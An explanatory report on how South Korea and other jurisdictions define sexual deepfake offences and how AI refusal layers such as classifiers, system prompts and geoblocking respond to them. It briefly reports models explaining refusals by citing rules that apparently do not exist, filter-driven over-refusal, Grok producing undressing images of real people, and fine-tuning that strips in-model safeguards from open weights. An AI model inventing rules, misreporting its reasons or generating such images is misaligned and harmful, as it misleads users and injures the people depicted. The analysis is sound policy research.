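# How Legal Definitions of Sexual, Child-Protection and Deepfake Harm Differ by Country, and How AI Refusal Policies Should Respond

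## Refusal policies and the legal questions they must answer

A refusal policy is the set of rules that determines which requests an AI system declines. A large part of any such policy covers sexual material, because a general chatbot or image generator can produce many kinds of it, including erotic fiction, pornography with invented people, and fake nudes of a colleague. A few of these kinds are crimes nearly everywhere, but countries disagree about many of the others.

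Criminal law differs between countries, and in federations often between states, but a developer usually trains one model and offers it across most of the world. These differences matter most for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. A sexual deepfake is a fabricated or altered image, video or audio recording that depicts a real, identifiable person naked or in sexual activity. Child sexual abuse material is sexual material involving children, though countries differ on how far the term covers synthetic, drawn or written work.

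OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the output of the company's image tools alone at 4 billion pictures a week. Software sorts image requests in seconds, and no lawyer reviews them individually. The software generally cannot determine whether the person in a photograph consented or what the user will do with the result.

### Where a refusal happens

A company's written policy covers only part of what its product does. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave but leaves out much of the surrounding product, including monitoring and enforcement, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). The Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models in use do not fully match the Spec, partly because no training process covers every case.

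The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, traces a model's output to choices at several stages. A refusal policy can take effect at each of them. The earliest is the choice of training data, from which a developer can remove explicit pictures or anything sexual involving a minor. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered language models, found filtering useful for keeping out specialised knowledge about biological threats, but reported evidence of basic limits where the unwanted behaviour requires no precise information. Sexual writing surely falls into the second category. It is less clear whether the finding applies to pictures, since the experiments used text.

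In the next stage, refusal training, the developer shows the model many requests paired with the desired responses until the model itself declines the forbidden ones. An operator can then add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's conversation, and can easily mention a country there. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company's consumer products to openness when system messages or local laws significantly change a model's behaviour. The same passage bars localisation from overriding anything more important than matters such as tone and style, except to comply with the law, and that exception covers most of what is in dispute about sexual content.

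Classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or results against a policy and block whatever breaks it, handle much of the remaining enforcement. Those that can check finished results are called output classifiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sequence of checks in one product. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks the prompt together with any uploaded picture, and also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

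OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts designed to provoke forbidden images. For one of the two versions of the generator, 89.1% of the sexual prompts ended in a block, 10.4% produced an acceptable picture, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. These percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% is a single image and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Ordinary users also send such prompts far less often. OpenAI scored the images against its own policy, not against any country's law.

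Blocking can also lead to over-refusal, which means declining a request that is lawful and harmless. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counted refusals separately at each stage of a filtered chatbot. The input filter stopped 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 24 of the safe prompts in XSTest, which only look dangerous (the published version has 250). Without the filter, the experiment recorded only three refusals of harmless prompts, and one of those was an error in which a keyword detector misclassified the model's answer as a refusal. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from the filter rather than the model.

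Classifiers can also miss more abuse images for some racial groups than for others. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for abuse images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, noted that in the published results the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for disclosing this gap, since other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable.

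Operators can change some classifiers' rules without retraining them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a classifier that receives its policy as text each time it runs, so an operator could in principle supply a different policy for each country. Someone would still have to write each policy, and the classifier would still have access only to the request and the result.

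The last two layers, account rules and geoblocking, limit the user's access. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced account rules with its new classifier. Under these rules, a user who tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT receives a warning and a 24-hour pause, and the conversation is removed. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Geoblocking switches off a function for users who appear to be in a given country.

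Users can rarely tell which layer produced a refusal. Asking the model does not help much. The Board cautions that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable, and it found explanations that referred to rules that apparently did not exist.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The operator of a hosted model can use all of these layers. A hosted model is one that users reach through a service its operator controls and can change at any time, while an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. The two differ in how people access them, so the same model can be both. A company that puts an open-weight model behind its own website is running a hosted service and can use every layer, while a hobbyist running the same model at home has only what the downloaded file contains.

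| Layer | Can it differ by country? | What remains after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No; one model serves everyone | The effect stays in the model, at least in part |
| Refusal training | Only if the model learns the country from the conversation | Present at first; further training can remove it |
| System prompt | Yes | Whoever runs the model writes it |
| Classifiers | Yes | Whoever runs the model decides whether to add them |
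| Account rules | Yes | Nothing, unless someone offers the model as a service |
| Geoblocking | Yes; that is its purpose | Nothing, unless someone offers the model as a service |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty controls that apply while a model is running and judged that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. That judgment assumes that the company running the service cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. Fine-tuning, or further training by someone who has the weights, removes the controls inside the model, although controls on an outside platform can remain. So someone who downloads the model does not get the controls that are easiest to adapt to a particular country.

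### What a criminal offence consists of

Lawyers break an offence down into elements, each of which the prosecution must prove before a court can convict. The Attorney-General's Department's *Commonwealth Criminal Code*, an Australian government guide for practitioners, sorts the physical elements into conduct, the results of conduct, and the circumstances in which either occurs. Fault elements are separate and concern the defendant's state of mind. The terms vary between legal systems, but the method works for most of them and shows where two statutes with similar titles differ.

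The first question is what conduct the law punishes. A statute on sexual images may punish making them, sharing them, possessing them, or some combination. A sharing offence does not cover a file that never leaves the user's device, but a making offence is complete once the picture exists. Possession is not an action in the ordinary sense, and the Australian guide treats it as a "state of affairs". The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, counts possession as an act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. That could matter for a user who asks an image generator for one picture, receives a more extreme one and deletes it at once.

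The circumstances of an offence include who is depicted. The relevant questions are whether the person is real, whether anyone could recognise them, whether they are a child, and whether the statute goes by actual or apparent age. An invented figure has no actual age, so a statute that depends on a birth date does not cover it without another provision.

The absence of consent may be an element of an offence, or its presence may be a defence. According to the Australian guide, the line between the two is often contentious. It matters in practice because the prosecution must bring evidence on an element, while a defendant who relies on a defence normally has to point to some evidence for it first. Developers face a similar choice when they write a refusal policy. Because the system cannot observe consent, they must either have it refuse until the user shows consent or have it allow the request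 until something suggests consent is absent.

The *Model Penal Code* sets out four grades of mental state. Suppose a user puts a teenager's face into a sexual picture. The user acts purposely if they aim to make a picture of a minor, knowingly if they are aware that the face belongs to a minor, recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial risk that it does, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that any careful person would have noticed. A legislature can also attach different grades to different elements of one offence. In the Australian guide's example of threatening a federal official, the threat must be intentional, but the prosecution need not prove any fault about the victim being an official. Legislatures can treat age the same way. Some offences also require a further purpose, such as an intention to humiliate or to distribute.

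Ignorance of the law is seldom a defense. Under the *Model Penal Code*, prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant knew the conduct was criminal unless the statute requires it. The Code makes an exception for people who relied on an official statement of the law, but this doesn't cover users who assumed something was legal because an app had a button for it.

The final part of a legal definition is its exceptions, which commonly cover police work and medical use. South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes is a good example of how these elements work because several of them have changed since the law was adopted in 2020.

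When an AI system decides whether to refuse a request, it has only the prompt, perhaps a photograph, and perhaps some account history. It can judge nudity fairly well and apparent age roughly, but it cannot determine consent, purpose or later sharing. A refusal policy therefore cannot copy the legal definition of an offence. The developer has to choose where the policy should be broader than the statute and where it should be narrower.

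### Rules other than crimes

Prosecutors enforce criminal law against people for what they have already done. Three other kinds of legal rule apply to the same pictures but bind different people.

A product ban applies to the tool, so a company breaks it by offering the product, even if no user has harmed anyone. One example is the European Union's ban on nudification tools, software made to turn an ordinary picture of a person into a nude one. A removal duty applies to the platform where material appears. It typically covers non-consensual intimate material, meaning real or fabricated intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Such a duty can require a website to delete a picture within a deadline without settling whether the generator should have refused to make it. A civil claim belongs to the person depicted, who can sue for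 money or for an order to stop. It needs no prosecutor, and courts generally require less proof than in a criminal trial.

These categories developed when one company hosted an image and someone else supplied it. *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, published by *Just Security*, argues that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, ended that separation by making the sexual images that then circulated on the platform. On this view, removal only deals with images one at a time, and regulators should judge the generator as they would an unsafe product. The argument is persuasive for a tool that undresses strangers on a simple prompt. It is harder to apply to a general image editor, where the same edit may be criminal or harmless depending on consent. The article responds that legitimate uses are a poor defence when the harm is severe, foreseeable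 and open to proportionate controls. Most of the difficult cases then depend on which controls count as proportionate.

### Six test requests

Six requests make it possible to compare laws and policies on the same facts.

1. The private nude: a user asks for a nude made from a photograph of a real adult, without that person's consent, and keeps the result private.
2. The swimwear picture: a user asks for a picture of a real adult in swimwear, also without consent.
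3. The invented adult: a user asks for a realistic nude of an adult who does not exist.
4. The composite: a user asks for a sexual composite image, one that joins a real person's face to another body or scene, using the face of a real 17-year-old.
5. The drawing: a user asks for a drawn sexual image of an invented character who looks under age.
6. The story: a user asks for a written sexual story about adults.

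The private nude tests whether making an image is enough to break the law when only the user ever sees it. The swimwear picture tests where "sexual" or "intimate" begins, because the same clothing is unremarkable on a beach. The invented adult is not a real person whose consent could be missing, so the remaining questions are whether general pornography rules apply and whether a figure without a birth date looks adult enough. The composite involves a real child whom nobody photographed in a sexual situation. The age is set at 17 because in many countries a person of that age can lawfully consent to sex but still counts as a child under the law on sexual images. The drawing looks like a child but involves no real one, and the story has no image.

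The same request can be a crime in one country, a breach of the service's terms in another and lawful expression in a third. Terms of service often go further than the law. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, forbids sexualising anyone under 18 and makes no exception for places where the law is narrower. Such a rule is part of a global floor, the set of requests a developer refuses in every country, whatever local law allows. A local rule applies only to users or uses connected with a particular country. OpenAI's guide also makes companies that use its models responsible for their users' compliance with applicable law, which it notes may vary by jurisdiction.

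In January 2026, X adopted one rule that applied worldwide and one that varied by jurisdiction. The change followed what Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described as a global backlash that included bans and warnings by some governments. According to the company's statement, as DW quoted it, the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", so whether a user could generate them would depend on where the user appeared to be.

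Such a rule requires a list of countries, which someone has to compile by checking the legal elements of each country's statutes, most of which do not mention bikinis. The rule also depends on the user's location, though the person in the picture may live elsewhere. Other developers have said less about their approach. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all instruct users not to break local laws, but it could not establish what principles the companies follow when a national law conflicts with international human rights standards.

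## South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes

Most of South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes is in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. The article's title on the official English contents page (Ministry of Justice, 2024) is "Distribution of False Video Products". That title is now too narrow, because since October 2024 the article has also covered people who make a sexual deepfake purely for themselves and people who only keep or watch one.

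### The elements of Article 14-2

The offence is editing, combining or otherwise processing a photograph, video or audio recording of a real person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that may arouse sexual desire or shame. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report on how Gyeonggi Province handles these crimes, reproduces the wording in force in November 2025.

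That wording does not require the use of AI. Most of the material in the 124 first-instance judgments under the article that 한 (2024) studied in *미디어 플랫폼 속 성적 인격권 침해* was crudely edited rather than sophisticated fakery. The article also covers sound alone, so a cloned voice in a fabricated sex recording would count.

The requirement of an original recording leaves a gap. An image model trained on enough pictures of a celebrity can draw that celebrity from the name alone, without the user editing anything. 백 and 박 conclude that the offence does not cover a fake with no original, and they expect more people to exploit this as the technology improves. A prosecutor could argue that the photographs in the training data are the original, but that would be a bold reading of a criminal statute. 백 and 박 also describe posts that put a woman's ordinary photograph next to a stranger's sex video, so that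 viewers take her for the woman in the video. Whoever posts them has altered neither file and so falls outside Article 14-2, although the damage to her can be just as bad.

The prosecution has to show that the editing was against the person's will. The article also covers people who change their minds, or who agreed to only part of what the offender did. If someone consented to the editing but not to the distribution, distributing it is still an offence.

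The phrase "may arouse sexual desire or shame" is the vaguest part. It does not list body parts or require nudity, and it covers images capable of arousing either feeling, whether or not they did so. The legal scholar Jeong Gyeong-hwan, whose argument 백 and 박 summarise, wants the legislature to define more precisely the covered material, the degree of editing and how identifiable the victim must be, because the same technology also serves legitimate creative work. Han would base the offence on a right not to be sexually objectified against one's will. That would make the protected interest clearer, but a court or a classifier would still lack a test for whether a given picture of someone in a swimsuit is covered.

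### From the 2017 case to the 2024 amendment

South Korea had obscenity offences long before 2020, but the Criminal Act's ban on making obscene "objects" did not cover computer files. Between April and November 2017, a man named Lee commissioned a stranger on social media to make 17 nude composites with the faces of women he knew. Lee then lost his phone, and the person who found it passed the pictures to the victims. Two military courts sentenced Lee to eight months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction for the composites because a computer file is not an "object", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*. The Court had already interpreted the related offence of distributing obscene material the same way. Article 14-2 existed by the time of the ruling, but it could not apply to what Lee had done three years before it was enacted.

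The National Assembly added Article 14-2 in March 2020. Under the original article, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it. Han found that this requirement often decided whether a defendant was guilty, and that courts interpreted it strictly. A person who made fake nudes of a colleague and told nobody may well have committed no crime under the article.

In August 2024, a series of cases at universities and then schools made sexual deepfakes a national scandal. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the scandal to 19 August. The National Assembly passed the amendment less than six weeks later, on 26 September, and it took effect on 16 October, the day it was promulgated. Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* lists the new penalties alongside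 the old ones.

| Conduct | Offence of 2020 | Since 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years, only with intent to distribute | Up to 7 years, with no such intent required |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing online for profit | No minimum sentence | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years |

A court can impose a fine instead of prison for every offense except distribution for profit. The maximum fine is 50 million won (about $36,000) for making or distributing sexual deepfakes and 30 million won for possessing or viewing them.

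The change to the offence of making sexual deepfakes matters most for AI services. Whether making a picture is a crime no longer depends on what the user plans to do with it, which the service has no way to check.

### What a viewer has to know

Some lawmakers worried that the penalty for viewing could apply to people who come across a clip by accident. On 25 September 2024 the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee therefore added the word "knowingly" to the paragraph on possession and viewing, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024).

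Press accounts of the next day's vote contradict each other. Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), a Korea Herald story, described the protection for unknowing viewers as part of the legislation that passed. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*, the opposition moved to delete "knowingly" before the final vote, and the Assembly agreed. The enacted text supports the second account, since paragraph 4 covers anyone who possesses, purchases, stores or views the material and does not include the word "knowingly".

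Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, a person who is unaware of the facts that make up an offence does not commit it unless a statute specifically provides otherwise. Article 14-2, the deepfake provision, contains no such exception, so The Asia Business Daily was wrong to infer that the law can now punish people who had no idea they were looking at a deepfake. Neither Article 14-2 nor the parallel offence of possessing sexual recordings filmed without consent contains the word "knowingly", but in April 2026 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) described both possession offences as starting when a person takes control of a file knowing what it is.

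That judgment concerned possession, but the same knowledge requirement should probably apply to viewing. It is less clear what "knowing what it is" includes. Lack of consent is part of the offence, and someone who watches a stranger's clip can often only guess at it. The lawmakers who wanted the extra word were also worried about investigations, and a rule about guilt does little to help someone whose phone the police have already taken.

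### Files saved before the law changed

The same judgment, 2026Do541 of 30 April 2026, settled how the law treats old collections. Between December 2014 and May 2020, the defendant saved 113 real sexual recordings, with no sign that the women in them had agreed to their distribution. Between May 2019 and December 2020, the defendant also saved 195 fabricated images. One put the face of a woman from the defendant's university department on a picture of a bare-breasted stranger. Investigators seized everything on 16 December 2024, exactly two months after possession of fabricated images became an offence.

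The Gwangju High Court acquitted the defendant of possessing both sets of files. It held that the prosecution had to prove that, after each offence took effect, the defendant did something beyond the original saving to maintain or strengthen control over the files. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that leaving the files on the phone was enough. Possession means keeping something under one's control, and the offence continues until that control ends.

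But the Court also held that a new offence cannot apply to conduct from before it existed. For the fabricated images, the punishable period ran only from 16 October to 16 December 2024, and the High Court was right to acquit for the earlier years. For the real recordings, the period began on 19 May 2020. The Supreme Court sent the whole case back to the High Court, so its judgment settled the rule but did not itself convict anyone of possession.

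Korean Law Demystified!'s *Possession as a Continuing Offense*, a commentary on the case, leaves out the limit and so describes a broader rule than the judgment does, with a single unbroken offence from the first acquisition onward. The commentary is still right that anyone who has the files needs to get rid of them once such an offence takes effect, and in 2024 they had no grace period in which to do so.

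The ruling also means that some people who cannot be convicted of making a sexual deepfake can be convicted of keeping it. The defendant made the classmate's picture in May 2019, before Article 14-2 made that a crime, but keeping it became a crime five years later. The case was about files on the defendant's own devices, but the reasoning might extend to pictures stored in a user's account with an online image generator, since the user can open and delete them.

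### Two acquittals

*Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) describes the trial of a man accused of sharing AI-generated pictures of nude women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that the women were virtual. The district court in Goyang, a city near Seoul, found that the evidence did not establish whether there was any real victim, and acquitted him. The acquittal rested on a lack of proof, and the court did not declare AI nudes lawful in general. But the prosecution has to connect the picture to an actual person, which gets harder as generators produce convincing faces that belong to nobody.

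In August 2025 the Hongseong branch of the Daejeon District Court acquitted a man in his forties who had posted a composite image of a particular woman in her underwear, together with her name and age, in May 2024. He had received the image from someone he didn't know. Prosecutors had charged him with distributing obscene material under the Information and Communications Network Act. The image did not explicitly show sexual parts or acts, and the court saw no great difference between it and an ordinary underwear advertisement, according to KBC Gwangju Broadcasting's *A woman in her underwear in her 40s who posted composite photos* (2025), which the man's law firm republished on its website.

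The court did not directly address Article 14-2 because the prosecutors charged obscenity instead, for reasons that are unclear. Obscenity in Korean law requires a blatant depiction of sexual parts or acts. Article 14-2 covers images that may arouse sexual desire or shame, which can be much milder, and it applies to people who distribute composites that others made. A developer therefore cannot conclude from this case that underwear composites are legal in South Korea.

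### The bill on fictional people

Huh Young and nine other Democratic Party lawmakers introduced a bill in 2026 in response to cases including the Goyang acquittal. It would apply to anyone who uses AI or similar technology to make sexually explicit material of a fictional person whom viewers could mistake for a real one. The penalties would match those in Article 14-2: up to seven years in prison for making or distributing the material, and up to three for possessing, buying, storing or watching it.

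Jung reported on 11 August 2026 that a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had received the bill for detailed review. No vote has been reported since, so the bill remains a proposal.

The bill's sponsors are right that Article 14-2 becomes hard to enforce, even when the woman in the picture is real, if a defendant can always claim that she does not exist. But the bill goes much further than that problem requires. It removes the victim and her consent from the offence and makes realism the test instead, so a person who generated a realistic image of an invented adult at home and showed nobody could face seven years in prison. The current maximum for distributing obscene material online is one year. A narrower law could have dealt with the problem of proof, for example by requiring the defendant to point to some evidence that the picture was wholly synthetic.

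### Damages when nobody else saw the picture

Two civil rulings from 2026 concern deepfakes that no evidence showed had ever left the maker's hard drive. In mid-2024 the defendant used an AI bot on Telegram to make eight videos with one woman's face on another woman's body. A criminal court found that the defendant meant to distribute the material and imposed a five-year prison sentence, which is now final. Two victims then sued separately. The Seoul Central District Court awarded one of them 8 million won (about $5,800) on 28 May, and the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the other 12 million won (about $8,600) on 8 July.

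Neither court had evidence that the defendant had shown the videos to anyone. Both held that living with the possibility of distribution was itself a psychological injury that deserved compensation, according to Korean Law Demystified!'s *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough*. The commentary presents making a deepfake as a civil wrong independent of any conviction. That may well be right, but these two cases are weak evidence for it, because both courts adopted the findings of the same criminal judgment and did not have to establish the facts themselves. They are also first-instance decisions about one defendant. Their reasoning does help explain why the legislature was willing to punish people for making deepfakes even if they never share them, since the victim has to trust the maker not to.

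### Reports, arrests and requests for help

People often mix up the widely circulated Korean figures on sexual deepfakes. The table lists five of them separately, all from the official statistics that 백 and 박 collect.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) |
| Offences in police crime statistics | 259 | 170 | 168 | 550 |
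| Suspects | 78 | 85 | 120 | 506 (to 25 October) |
| Support cases at the national victims' centre | 176 | 212 | 423 | 1,384 |
| Removal requests by the communications regulator | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,107 |

All five figures rose steeply in 2024, but ratios between the rows would be unreliable. The police received 964 reports in less than ten months but recorded only 550 offences for the full year, perhaps because the crime statistics put cases with child victims in a different category. Some of the rise must also reflect publicity that autumn, when the government was urging victims to come forward. Of the 506 suspects, 411 were teenagers, and 78 of those were too young for criminal punishment.

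Later police figures use yet another definition. In November 2025, the police announced that a year-long crackdown on all kinds of online sexual violence had led to 3,557 arrests, Herald Business reports. They counted 1,553 deepfake cases, 35.2% of the total, including child abuse material made with deepfake technology. That percentage implies a total of about 4,400 cases, but the published number of solved cases was 3,411, so the breakdown by type probably includes unsolved cases.

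Support figures count people who need help, whether or not they go to the police. A special team at the national centre helped 1,807 deepfake victims, 97% of them women, and provided services such as counselling and deletion 18,523 times. The regulator counts online items, and hundreds of them can involve the same victim. By August 2026, it had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

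Courts have been more lenient than the maximum penalties suggest. Supreme Court data on 87 defendants charged under Article 14-2 between June 2020 and June 2024 show 34 suspended prison sentences, 24 prison terms, 14 fines and two acquittals. In Han's sample, 48.8% of defendants received suspended sentences and 22% went to prison. In Cho Hye-min's later review of 152 judgments, which 백 and 박 also summarise, 47.2% of offenders received suspended sentences and 42.8% went to prison. Most of these offences probably predate the heavier penalties, so the figures are a poor guide to current sentencing.

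In 2023, the police suspended 38.2% of investigations under Article 14-2, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes overall. Officials at an Amnesty International forum in August 2026 said overseas platforms and easy-to-use AI tools make punishment and removal harder, according to Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. When the police can't find the offender, a refusal by the image generator may be the only effective control.

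### The AI Basic Act

Article 14-2 targets people who make, share, keep or watch sexual deepfakes. It does not require a company that runs an image generator to refuse requests, though the company might still be accused of helping its users commit a crime. In 2024 the police opened a preliminary inquiry into Telegram on suspicion of abetting the production and distribution of sexual deepfakes, but Telegram is mainly a platform for sharing material, and a case against a general image tool would differ.

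South Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and does not require AI systems to refuse requests for sexual deepfakes. Its rules on generative AI mainly require telling users that they are dealing with AI and labelling its output, but labelling a fake nude does not prevent its creation. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* reports criticism that the Act overlooks gendered harms such as deepfake abuse.

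Lawmakers are still trying to add duties through other legislation. In June, *조인철 의원, '우리아이 AI 안심 패키지법' 발의...유해정보 노출 방지* (박, 2026) described a bill that would require AI services to build in stronger protection for children and teenagers. *이주희 의원 "AI 정서적 의존·에이전트 위험, 실효성 있는 보호 체계 마련할 것"* (남, 2026) reported that a separate law to protect AI users was still only a proposal at the end of November. So a company that refuses to make sexual deepfakes for Korean users does so because the user would be committing a crime, rather than because the AI Basic Act requires it to refuse.

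### The test requests under Korean law

The private nude has the clearest answer of the six test requests. A user who turns a real adult's photograph into a nude without consent commits the offence of making a sexual deepfake, which carries up to seven years in prison. Saving the file also fits the wording of the possession offence. Since October 2024, it has been no defence that the user never shows the image to anyone. The answer is doubtful if the user types a famous name instead of uploading a photograph, because there is no original image, but a refusal policy has no good reason to treat the two requests differently.

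The swimwear picture may or may not be illegal. It alters a real person's photograph against her will, so its legality depends on whether the result may arouse sexual desire or shame. The Hongseong ruling doesn't settle this because it applied the stricter obscenity test. Context would presumably matter, since editing a colleague's staff photograph to put her in a bikini and a suggestive pose looks much closer to the offence than changing the swimsuit in a holiday snapshot. A filter that blocks only nudity would allow both.

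Article 14-2 covers images and sound, so it does not apply to the written story about adults, and would not even if the characters were real people. Posting the story publicly could still break the Network Act, which bans distributing obscene material, including text. The two requests involving minors, the composite and the drawing, raise questions under a separate child-protection statute. In 2026, the Cheonan branch of the Daejeon District Court acquitted a buyer of composites of young celebrities of charges under that statute.

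Generating a sexual image of an invented adult in private is lawful for now, though publishing an explicit one could count as distributing obscene material. This entry is the most likely to change. If the bill on fictional people passes in its present form, a realistic nude of an invented person would carry the same maximum sentence as a fake nude of a real colleague. An operator that had allowed the first and blocked the second would then have to rewrite its rule for South Korea.

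## Sexual deepfakes of adults in other legal systems

South Korea punishes people who make, share or keep a sexual deepfake of an adult, and few other places punish all three. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the law in more than a dozen jurisdictions. Many punish distribution, and a smaller but growing number also punish making the deepfake or asking someone else to make it. Bailie observes that each legislature framed its offence to fit its existing criminal law. This helps explain why the offences differ so much even where governments had similar aims.

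### Making, sharing and keeping

In the United States, the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to use an "interactive computer service" to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", its term for a realistic fake intimate picture of an identifiable person. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes "interactive computer service" as a broad term that covers most online applications. A person who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop does not break this law. Canada and Ireland also target distribution.

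England and Wales went further on 6 February 2026, when a section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect, making it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to request one. Requesting an image is an offence even if nobody makes it, and regardless of where in the world the recipient of the request is. The request offence would cover someone like Lee, who commissioned nude composites from a stranger in the Korean case of 2017.

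A prompt typed into an image generator is harder to treat as a request under the Act, which describes requests made to a person or persons. This matters little if the generator produces the image, since the user has then presumably created it. If the generator refuses, the user may have committed no offence, because English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try, such as creating a purported intimate image.

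Florida, Texas and several Australian states also punish making sexual deepfakes of adults. The Netherlands punishes producing, distributing and possessing them, which makes its law the closest match to South Korea's in Bailie's survey, though its maximum sentences are far lower.

| Jurisdiction | Making | Sharing | Possessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | — | 2 years | — |
| Canada | — | 10 years | — |
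| Ireland | — | 7 years | — |
| Australia (federal) | Raises the sentence for sharing | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made the image | — |
| England and Wales | 6 months; the same for requesting | 6 months, or 2 years with certain motives | — |
| Florida | 5 years; the same for soliciting | 5 years, if malicious | 5 years, with intent to promote it maliciously |
| Texas | 1 year | 1 year | — |
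| New South Wales | 3 years | 3 years | — |
| Victoria | 3 years | 3 years | — |
| South Australia | 2 years | 2 years | — |
| Netherlands | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |

The US federal figure and the English figure for making come from the statutes, and most of the others come from Bailie. A dash means the deepfake offences compared here do not cover the act. The six-month English maximum for making will rise to 51 weeks if a long-pending change to magistrates' powers takes effect.

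The breadth of an offence does not predict its maximum sentence. Canada has a fairly narrow offence and the highest maximum in the table, while England punishes even requesting a sexual deepfake but caps the sentence at six months. South Korea's maximum for making one is fourteen times England's. Ranking countries by sentence would therefore give a developer a poor guide to which requests are unlawful in each country.

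### Consent, motive and harm

An English prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally created the image, that the person shown did not consent to its creation, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. Motive is irrelevant. Whether a belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out, so a user who never asked will find it hard to claim one. The Act allows a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the defendant must prove, and ministers have two years to review how the defence works.

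Under the US Act, the prosecution must prove lack of consent and also that the publisher intended to cause harm or that the publication caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. In many cases the victim's own evidence should be enough to prove harm. The requirement is harder to meet if she never learns about the picture, because the prosecution then probably has to prove that the publisher intended harm. Consent to the making of an image does not establish consent to its publication.

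Two further conditions protect speech. The image must not be a matter of public concern, and it must not depict something that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Congress also applied the second condition to real photographs, where it makes sense, but it fits fakes poorly. An actor who once appeared nude in a film has not exposed anything that a fabricated sex scene shows, though a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

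Ireland's more serious offence requires that the sender intended to cause harm or was reckless about causing it. A lesser Irish offence has no such requirement and carries a much lower maximum penalty. Under Canada's Criminal Code and the Australian federal offence, recklessness concerns consent rather than harm, so it is enough that the sender consciously ignored the risk that the person had not agreed. In the Netherlands, a distributor can be guilty if they should have known that the image was made without consent.

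Supporters of requiring harm or a bad motive argue that criminal law should not punish satire or honest mistakes. Critics respond that many offenders can plausibly deny wanting to hurt anyone, particularly if they meant the picture for themselves. Bailie notes that some countries have adopted consent-based offences that require no proof of motive. The choice between these approaches makes little practical difference for an image generator, because it can observe neither consent nor motive.

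### Underwear and swimwear

US federal law takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier statute on civil claims. That definition covers images of the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, along with sexually explicit conduct and certain images of sexual fluids. It does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating.

The English definition, in section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, is wider. It includes sexual acts and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and it treats those parts as exposed if only underwear covers them or if they show through wet or transparent clothing. It also covers a picture in which something, such as a black bar or a cartoon face, hides no more of the body part than underwear would. Ireland's Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 covers images of underwear over the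 same parts, and Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covers the genital or anal area "whether bare or covered by underwear".

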